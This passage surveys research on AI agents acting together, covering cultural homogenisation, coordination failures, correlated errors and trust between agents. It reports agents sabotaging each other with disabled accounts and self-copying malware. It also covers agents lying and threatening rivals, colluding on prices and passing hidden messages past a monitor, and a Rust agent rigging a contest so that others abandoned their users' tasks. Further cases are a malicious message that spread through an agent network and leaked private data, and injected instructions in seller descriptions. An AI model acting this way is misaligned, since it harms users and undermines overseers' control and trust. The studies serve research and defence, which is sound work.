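The default therefore matters most for people whose language doesn't reveal their culture. A Japanese employee who writes in Japanese gives the model a strong clue, but an Indian who writes in English does not. For Indian participants, the first celebrity the model suggested was never the one they eventually wrote about. Knowing the writer's culture would still not be enough in a group chat with members in Osaka and Ohio, because a message that seems polite to one reader may seem evasive to another.

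### Treating AI differently in different countries

The people in a group also have their own customs for dealing with machines. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025), people in Japan and the United States played two games that set self-interest against mutual benefit. Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans. In Japan, the researchers did not find this willingness to exploit cooperative machines.

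The researchers suggest that guilt explains the difference. According to LMU Munich's *Philosophy*, a university announcement of the study, people in the West feel remorse when they exploit a person but not when they exploit a machine, while people in Japan feel equally guilty about both. Jurgis Karpus speculates that driverless taxis might therefore catch on in Tokyo long before they do in Berlin or New York.

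A comparison of only two countries can't show which of the many differences between them is responsible for the result. But the result is a reason for caution about the earlier finding that people cooperate less with a partner once they know it is a bot. How much honest labelling reduces cooperation may depend on where people live.

### AI as a carrier of culture

Some scholars see AI as a cultural technology and think it is a mistake to picture it as an outsider with its own customs. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also changed how people pass on and organise what they know. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, explains that a cultural technology changes how ideas travel from mind to mind, and describes language models as a new form of information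 retrieval.

On this view, some standardisation is unsurprising and may bring large benefits. Print helped to standardise spelling, but it also let far more people read and publish. The comparison doesn't show that AI's effects will have the same balance. Yakura and colleagues point out that a few companies' models talk to huge numbers of people, which makes AI more like early broadcasting than like many independent printers.

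Translation is the clearest case in which AI could add variety. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native speakers produced a more varied set of English metaphors than native speakers. Non-native speakers who used AI could work with it in their own language and have the result translated, and 84 of 228 did. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of the other groups that used AI, but translation may not be the cause, because they chose which language to use. Non-native speakers who wrote without AI produced even more varied metaphors, so translation would add variety mainly by including people who could not otherwise have written in English. Speakers of small languages might gain even more from translation, since few foreign readers can understand them without it, but models have had the least text from which to learn those languages.

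Machines can also introduce ideas that no person has had. Brinkmann and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI now affects all three processes of cultural evolution: how new ideas arise (variation), how people pass them on (transmission), and which ones survive (selection). *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) gives the standard example of a new idea from a machine, Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in the board game Go. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. The program had found the move by playing against itself, whereas a writing assistant learns mostly from what people have already written.

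People can preserve such discoveries after the machine is gone. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that people learned strategies found by a machine and passed them on to others. Among other things, the strategy must be easy enough to teach, and people must be able to see that it works. They can quickly see that a winning move in Go works, but it is much harder to tell whether a new way of writing to one's boss is an improvement.

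## What goes wrong when agents must share resources and decisions?

A popular writing assistant can make people's work more alike even if its copies never interact. When copies share a server, a codebase or a decision, they also affect one another directly, which can cause failures that would not occur if each worked alone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts these failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. *Miscoordination* happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together, as when the Wikipedia bots undid each other's work. *Conflict* happens when agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. *Collusion* happens when agents cooperate although someone wanted them to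 compete, as when sellers agree to keep prices high.

Agents that share a goal can still fail when each follows a good rule that conflicts with the other's. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

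Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is also better at pursuing goals that harm others.

### Thirty agents and one branch name

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had groups of agents build a computer game together. Programmers who share code usually work on a *branch*, a separately named line of work that they later merge into the main version. In an early trial, 30 agents running on the same model started at once, and 18 of them gave their branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

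Other experiments had similar results. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group had to make something impressive, over half the agents built either a compiler, which translates programming languages, or a ray tracer, which draws scenes by following rays of light. They could talk to each other but did not divide up the possibilities.

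Such similarity helps in the naming game, where players need to choose the same word, but it can cause clashes when agents name branches, because each branch needs a different name. An agent that notices a clash and picks another name may clash again, since its copies are likely to pick the same alternative.

Similar behaviour can overwhelm a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,000. Asking more often may help one agent, but if all of them do it, none gains an advantage. The failure was partly a conflict, because the jobs competed for the same capacity. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that whether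 it works would depend on the agents' instructions and the model.

Agents do better when their tasks hardly depend on each other. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview a shared forum and had them search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the group's discoveries were outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

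Building the game required much closer cooperation. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were merged, often because they conflicted. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

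### Failures that come together

A group of similar agents may fail no more often on average than a varied group, but its failures are more likely to come all at once. Suppose each of *n* agents fails with probability *p*. The expected number of failures is *np*, whether or not the agents are alike. If every pair of agents has correlation *r*, the standard deviation, which measures how far the number typically strays from its average, is

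√[*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)].

A correlation of 0 means that one agent's failure doesn't make another's more likely, and a correlation of 1 means that they always fail together. The table gives the results for 100 agents that each fail 2% of the time.

| Correlation between any two agents | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9.9 |
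| 1 | 2 | 14.0 |

A correlation of 0.5 can arise when each agent follows a common decision about 71% of the time and otherwise decides for itself. The common decision is right on 98% of occasions, when fewer than one agent fails on average, and wrong on the other 2%, when about 71 agents fail together. Ten or more agents would therefore fail together on about one occasion in 50, compared with about one in 29,000 if they were independent. An operator could still watch this group for a long time and conclude that it was more reliable than a group of independent agents.

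Researchers call reliance on the same decision rule *algorithmic monoculture*. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it but still leave society worse off, because the organisations make the same mistakes.

Using models from several companies may do less to prevent shared errors than one would hope. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any such measurement depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one compares. For example, if two models both miss the hardest questions,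 their shared errors are less surprising once one accounts for the difficulty of those questions.

Anthropic's experiments probably overstate how similar agents will be in practice. Its agents were copies of one model with nearly identical instructions, whereas agents in real use have different owners, memories and tasks, and run on different companies' models. Anthropic expects those agents to vary more, though still less than people would. It reports no human comparison for the branch names or the stories, so it is unclear how much the agents differed from people on those tasks.

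Different contexts also offer less protection when they overlap. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that many agents may work in one company's codebase or read the same popular website. If something there leads one agent to misbehave, it could affect the others too. Anderson therefore recommends using a different model to monitor agents, ideally one from another family.

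### Whom should an agent believe?

Agents that make decisions together also have to judge what the others tell them. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four simple scripted scouts that each described part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate, but the parts overlapped, so its lies would eventually contradict the others' reports. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. As that rate rose, the Sonnet models' route accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

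Anthropic also tested how well groups use information that only one member has, using what psychologists call a *hidden-profile* task. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Kim and Lee. All four know the same three points in Kim's favour, and each knows a different point in Lee's favour. If the points matter equally, each agent will think Kim is the better candidate, and they will discover that Lee is ahead by four points to three only if they share what they know.

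In 1985, Stasser and Titus introduced tasks in which group members must pool facts that only some of them have, and people do badly at them. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 analysis of many experiments in which groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts known to one member. These groups were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the facts from the start. For language models, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compares a group that has to pool its facts with a single agent that has them all. If the single agent succeeds where the group fails, the problem lies in the group's discussion, not the difficulty of the question.

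Anthropic made the same comparison with groups of four agents in 400 trials per model. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time. That is worse than the 50% expected by chance, because the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option.

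Making agents more sceptical of any report that differs from the rest might help protect them from the lying scout. But in the hiring example it would make the group less likely to choose Lee, because each point in Lee's favour also comes from only one agent. Making agents more trusting would help the group choose Lee, but would also make it easier for a liar to mislead them.

An agent can avoid this trade-off by judging each source on its record. The scout's lies contradict what others have seen, while a hidden fact adds to it. An agent that remembers who has been wrong can therefore distrust the liar without dismissing every claim that only one source makes. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so the two abilities can improve together. Anthropic compares this with human institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from people with a stake in the case but still protect a lone witness.

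A source's track record doesn't help when nobody can check it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had two agents explore a grid whose squares held rewards or hazards. Only one agent could see the map, and it had to tell the other what the squares were worth. Its instructions ranked the team's score above its own. Of its 128 reports, 72 were false. It often understated the value of the best square and overstated that of the second best, so that its partner took the smaller reward. The team could still collect both rewards, so these lies mostly changed which agent got credit for each.

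Status can also outweigh evidence. In another trial by Huang and colleagues, five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second agent recommended the treatment in the guidelines, and the third, a senior clinician with strong biases, recommended a wrong one. In ten runs, the last two agents never followed the clinician. When their instructions stressed the clinician's experience, they followed the wrong advice in all ten runs, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken. The runs show how much a few words can change this group's decision, but because they all used the same design, they don't establish how often agents defer to authority in general.

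In another trial, Huang and colleagues had ten agents discuss a false story. Seven searched popular news sources and three checked specialist ones. An eleventh agent summarised the discussion and wrongly judged the story true in six of ten runs. The seven agents outnumbered the others and also used more prominent sources. The researchers did not reverse the numbers in this trial, so it does not show whether the size of the group or the prominence of its sources misled the summariser.

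### How claims and secrets spread

These groups were small and short-lived. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) tested a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, had been exchanging messages for weeks. The agents could post on a forum, vote on each other's posts, send private messages and trade.

In one test, a single malicious message reached all six agents. Each revealed its owner's private data and passed the message on. The message circulated for more than twelve minutes without further help from the attacker, and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. By then it had caused over 100 calls to language models, which the owners paid for.

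A false accusation against one agent spread even more widely. The attacker got another agent to post it and a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it, and some of the agents invented evidence. When one agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", its comment received more downvotes than upvotes. The forum treated votes as a sign of reliability, but most of the voters had no information of their own about the accused agent.

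Caution could also backfire when agents sought confirmation before answering a request for private information, because the accounts that confirmed it belonged to the same attacker. Three accounts controlled by one person provide no more evidence than one, just as a hundred copies of a model do not provide a hundred independent opinions. Some agents recognised this and refused the request.

In another test, the attacker obtained a person's medical schedule and other private details through an intermediary agent. The intermediary rewrote the attacker's request as a friendly message of its own, so the agent that gave up the information saw no trace of the attacker. The intermediary's owner did not know about the exchange.

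Protective habits spread through the same network. A few agents began warning others about suspicious messages without being asked. One wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research describes this as an early sign of defence. These cases do not show how much safer the network became.

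### One program, three languages

Anthropic based its test of conflict on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each received an order to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. The agents started with no information about each other. Each order was reasonable by itself, but only one agent could carry out its order. Anthropic watched the agents for four hours and ran the test 120 times with each model.

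With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other and protect their own work by disabling accounts, shutting down each other's programs and disguising their own code, sometimes with malicious software that copied itself.

Some runs ended by *force*, when one of the three agents locked the others out. Others ended in *passivity*, when all but one agent gave up, or in a *truce*, when all three agreed on a solution. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or had not ended after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models ended within two hours.

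With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which is strong evidence that agents with incompatible orders can stop fighting. In many of the truces, agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to step in. But some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were not peaceful before the truce, as one agent locked the others out and later reversed this. More capable models can also use force more quickly.

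An agreement between agents may not be what their users want. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. When it won, the others gave up the task their users had given them. Their users might have accepted this, but had not agreed to the contest.

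Using identical models could have affected these results in either direction. Three copies may escalate in the same way at the same time, but they may also be better at predicting what the others will accept. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems built from the same model may be better at reasoning about one another. If so, agents from different companies might have more trouble reaching a truce.

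A shared decision can also stall without any sabotage. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), one agent promptly answered every attempt to arrange a meeting but always had an excuse. The honest agents often postponed the meeting past the requested week because nobody had specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone it.

A mediator may help in such cases. Huang and colleagues had three agents plan a festival for communities with incompatible customs, such as a musical performance and complete silence, both at noon. A fourth agent summarised each round and scored how close they were to agreement. Only one of three runs reached the target score when this agent merely summarised, but all three did when it also proposed compromises. However, the agent was scoring compromises it had proposed itself.

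### Competing for a server

Agents can harm each other without hostility, just by asking for what serves them best. In another trial by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each asked for between 2 and 8 units per round. If the total requested, *T*, was above 20, an agent that asked for *x* received only *x*(20/*T*)².

If all five agents ask for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, the total requested rises to 24. That agent gets 8 × (20/24)², or about 5.6, and the others get 2.8 each. The agent that asked for more gains 1.6 units, but the amount the group receives falls from 20 to 16.7. Under this formula, asking for 8 is best for each agent whatever the others ask for, but if all five do so, each gets only 2.

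Agents told to put their own work first overloaded the server, as the formula predicts. Those told to put the system first, or to value both goals, came closer to an efficient result, but none of the three sets of instructions completely prevented the overload. This is conflict in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, because all five agents would have been better off if they had all requested less.

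In a related trial, three agents had to divide up the three steps of a project, which would fail unless someone took each step. When two of the steps paid badly, the project failed in all three runs, although the agents had been told the rule. Each agent put off the low-paying steps and left them for another to take.

Huang and colleagues also found an alliance between agents that were supposed to compete. Three agents, A, B and C, waited in that order to use a processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but only 20 hours were available at a low price. An agent that finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, sometimes explaining that it was making an ally. C often moved A to the front in return. When such moves were free, A and C tended to finish both stages, using all 20 cheap hours and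 leaving none for B.

Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation. The alliance harmed B, but the queue's original rules were poor too. If nobody had changed the order, the three first stages would have taken 18 hours. The remaining two hours were too short for a second stage, and none of the agents could afford one at the higher price, so nobody would have finished, whereas the alliance let two jobs finish. An $80 fee for each move weakened the alliance.

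Agents found it harder to cooperate in secret. In ten runs, two agents running on GPT-4o-mini tried to pass a number past a third agent that was looking for hidden messages. They hadn't agreed on a code in advance, and they failed every time. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through a secret message board. Anderson notes that some reasoned they should continue because their peers were doing it. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group's example may have mainly encouraged agents that were misbehaving anyway. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

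Training that prevents one of these failures may encourage another. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to each other partly because it had trained them to work as assistants to a coordinating agent. Training agents to resist others carries the opposite risk. Claude lied to and threatened its rivals in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without that material or some business-specific training.

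### Why safe agents can form an unsafe team

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. Suppose one assistant can read a customer database but not send email, and another can send email but not read the database. Neither can leak the customers' names on its own, but they can do it together if the first passes the names to the second.

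*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that there are pairs of agents that never request a dangerous program when each works alone, whatever input they receive, but do so when they work together. Safety is therefore not *compositional*, meaning that a system made of safe agents can still be unsafe. The proof does not show that such pairs are common.

In an experiment, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as planning a trip to Springfield when several places have that name. Working alone, the model asked what the user meant. When one agent planned the trip and others made the bookings, none of them asked. The planner picked one of the places, and the others treated its choice as settled. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that just changing the order in which agents spoke greatly altered what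 a group did, even though all the agents had the same standards to follow.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics. In ten of them, the agents wrote proposals as business consultants, for example on how a bank could increase its profits. Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals, but their proposals followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale.

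Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often. When one agent in a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and continued without it. But single agents still scored 2.27 points higher among only the proposals that did what the client had asked. Human raters also found a gap, though Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model has one.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them, which would cost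 an average of $1,445 per patient even if nobody else was treated. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

A single agent running on Mythos Preview caught more cases than a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers, a difference of about 59 percentage points. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with two less capable models.

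Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists know from studies of bystanders who leave an emergency to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data. When they did notice that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it, because the fault lay outside their assigned part. Owners usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here that left nobody responsible for the result.

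Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. But another language model had identified these behaviours from the transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome. This could have influenced its classifications, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

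The researchers also tested the explanation more directly by changing the teams. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. Teams did about as well as single agents when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole program and everyone had a written safety specification. The specification alone hardly changed how often agents tested the program, so it probably worked by making their decisions more cautious.

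The explanation held up less well on a second task, a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on the sepsis task but the smallest on this one, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer who had tested Mythos Preview teams only on news recommendations would have had little warning of how they would behave on the sepsis task.

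## What happens when agents buy, sell and bargain for people?

In a market, the seller wants a high price and the buyer wants a low one. An agent that trades for someone has to find a deal worth making and also get that person a good share of the value.

### A market among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a rare test with real goods. For a week in December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let its Claude models trade belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers and haggled on the chat service Slack, and the employees could not step in.

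Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one version was real, meaning that people would hand over the goods, and the employees learned which one only after filling in a survey.

In the real market, the agents all ran on Opus and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Some were odd. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for being busy with a house move it had made up.

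In the two mixed markets, people completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each price difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. Anthropic cautions that it may have overestimated the price differences if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

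If both sides of a deal switched from Haiku to Opus, the two price effects would nearly cancel out, and the price would rise by only 23 cents. On price alone, a better agent mostly moves money from one person to another, and everyone has a reason to pay for one even if the group gains nothing. The extra deals could be a benefit, but some may have left people with weaker agents worse off.

The owners' instructions mattered less than the model. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less either.

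### Would people notice a weaker agent?

In the survey, the employees rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Employees also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results.

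This split could easily be luck. A fair coin tossed 28 times gives a result at least as uneven as 17 to 11, in either direction, about 35% of the time (a two-sided sign test).

But the test doesn't show that people are indifferent, because with only 28 people, a split had to be at least 20 to 8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 61% of all such people preferred the stronger model's results, as in this sample, a survey of this size would miss the preference about five times in six. Anthropic's conclusion that people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage is therefore plausible but uncertain. The disadvantage would probably be even harder to notice outside an experiment, because these employees saw the results of all four markets, while an ordinary customer sees only one.

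The employees had volunteered, worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and were trading with colleagues. Their enthusiasm, including the 46% who said they would pay for such a service, is therefore weak evidence of what the public would think. The comparison between the models is more reliable because Anthropic assigned them at random within the group. But strangers and companies may bargain much harder than colleagues who see each other regularly.

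### Too many offers

A buyer's agent often has to choose among many sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with agents acting for 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers wanted either Mexican food or a contractor. Their agents searched for suitable businesses, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one.

The researchers scored each purchase as *U* = *V* × *F* − *P*, where *V* is what the order is worth to the customer, set at twice its average price, *F* is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price paid. If a meal costs $12 on average, *V* is $24. A customer who pays $10 for it gains $14 if the restaurant meets every requirement, but loses $10 if it lacks the parking they asked for.

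Several models came close to the best possible result when given the three best matches. When agents had to search for themselves, having more options led to worse results. With 100 search results instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more, but its results also got worse.

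One reason may be that agents rarely waited for a second offer. They chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The ratio is imprecise because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero, and it was only 4.5 when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. But the preference appeared in every model that could complete purchases, so in such a market a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its food.

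Some businesses also tried to manipulate the agents with fake awards, invented reviews or text disguised as instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to a business whose description contained false instructions.

### Do newer agents bargain better?

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers, each negotiating with a single seller. All three models are now at least a year old. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, they have $40 to divide. The buyer's score is its share of that $40, so a price of $60 scores 1 and a price of $98 scores 0.05.

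Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but the buyers' scores clustered near zero. In about 90% of tasks, the three newer models did most of what a careful negotiator would do, but they still got poor prices. Telling GPT-5.4 to fight for its user raised its score by only 0.12.

Weaker models can't fully explain the buyers' poor results. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash on a medium reasoning setting, and the same model did badly against it as a buyer even on a higher setting. The seller always spoke first and opened above the buyer's limit. Perhaps the buyers treated any price below their limit as a success.

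In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents buy stock from simulated suppliers, the opening price was less extreme and the results were better. Scores ranged from 0.596 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.811 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.50 for an agent that accepted the supplier's first quote. Here too, agents hardly ever walked away, with only 73 of 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers ending without a deal. A supplier who knows that an agent will always buy has little reason to lower the price.

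Contacting more buyers doesn't guarantee a better deal. In one test in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 acted as a seller and contacted an average of 3.8 buyers, but sold to the buyer who valued the item most only 46.5% of the time.

An agent also makes choices that its owner never specified. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between real New York hotels, with prices that varied from task to task. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Results differed even within one model family. GPT-5.4 would pay about $107 more for an extra point in the review score, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, would pay about $500. Either trade-off can be reasonable, since some travellers prefer a better hotel, but travellers may not know that the choice of model determines which one they get.

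Five of the 28 models, all small, chose the first hotel in the list at least 88% of the time. A booking site could usually steer the people using these models to any hotel by listing it first.

### Sellers that write for machines

If agents choose from written descriptions, sellers have a reason to write them for agents. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Toolflation*, using 20 real programs that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. They first ran every program on every test case to find out which ones could answer each of 360 questions per platform.

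Each program had a seller agent that could rewrite the program's 300-character description every round. The agent received a real example of the program's output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each program. Its only instruction was to get the program chosen more often. The buyers' agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, received only the descriptions.

With all five models in the study, sellers claimed more and more features, including data that their programs usually failed to return. The exaggeration was mild with four of the models. With those four, descriptions in the last round averaged at most 0.8 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, and buyers got answers about as often as before.

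Sellers running on the fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made 4.7 such claims per description on Amazon. They also copied the most popular sellers until the descriptions looked alike. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, barely above the 28% expected from random choice. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

Tang and colleagues hid the sellers' names and past sales from the buyers, and buyers began each question with no memory of earlier ones. A program that had just failed could so fool the next buyer in the same way. Reviews or a memory of past purchases might have limited the damage, though sellers could try to manipulate reviews too.

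### Why rivals should sell at cost

Competition is supposed to protect buyers from high prices. The *Bertrand game* shows how. Suppose two shops sell the same mug, which costs them $10, to 100 customers who would each pay up to $20. Everyone buys from the cheaper shop, and the customers split evenly if the prices are equal.

If both shops charge $20, each sells 50 mugs and earns $500. If one cuts its price to $19.99, it sells all 100 and earns $999. The other shop then has the same reason to undercut it, and so on until the price is close to $10. At that point, neither shop can gain by changing its price alone, a situation economists call a *Nash equilibrium*.

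This changes if the shops meet again and again. Suppose *n* sellers all charge the high price and share a total profit of Π each round. If anyone undercuts, the others will sell at cost from then on. Each seller gives the next round a weight of δ, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. Keeping the high price is then worth

(Π/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/[*n*(1 − δ)].

Undercutting earns almost all of Π once and nothing afterwards. A seller therefore does at least as well by keeping the high price if Π/[*n*(1 − δ)] is at least Π, which means that

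δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

A high price is harder to maintain with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share and has more to gain from undercutting. To maintain it, sellers must place a weight on future profits of at least 0.5 if there are two of them, 0.67 if there are three and 0.875 if there are eight. Sellers who are patient enough can do this without communicating, as long as they can see each other's prices.

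The formula shows that a high price can last, but selling at cost in every round is also an equilibrium, so only experiments can show which outcome a particular set of agents will reach.

### Agents that keep prices high

Anthropic ran the Bertrand game with groups of three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit and paying a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, one warned in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

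Without the channel, the agents still matched each other's prices exactly by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but the evidence is weaker because honest competitors in a Bertrand game also end up charging identical prices, at cost. Anthropic does not report how far the matched prices were above the cost of 10.

Other studies have measured price levels. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could not talk to each other, and nobody told them to collude. Their products differed slightly, so even competitive prices would have been above cost.

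The agents charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices. Prices were higher when the instructions stressed not undermining profits than when they mentioned that a lower price sells more. When the researchers rewound some runs and added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes, the agent set a higher price, which suggests that this worry helps keep prices up.

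*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first kind of instructions, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs, but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second kind, they ended above the competitive level in 29%. Garra then tried three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices somewhat. Deducting the damages a court might be expected to award brought them close to the competitive level, and adding a seller that set its prices at random lowered them even more.

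The information an agent receives may explain much of the variation between studies. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two set-ups. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high, even when the goods were identical, which is when undercutting is most profitable. Prices fell close to cost when agents instead saw a summary of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 rounds.

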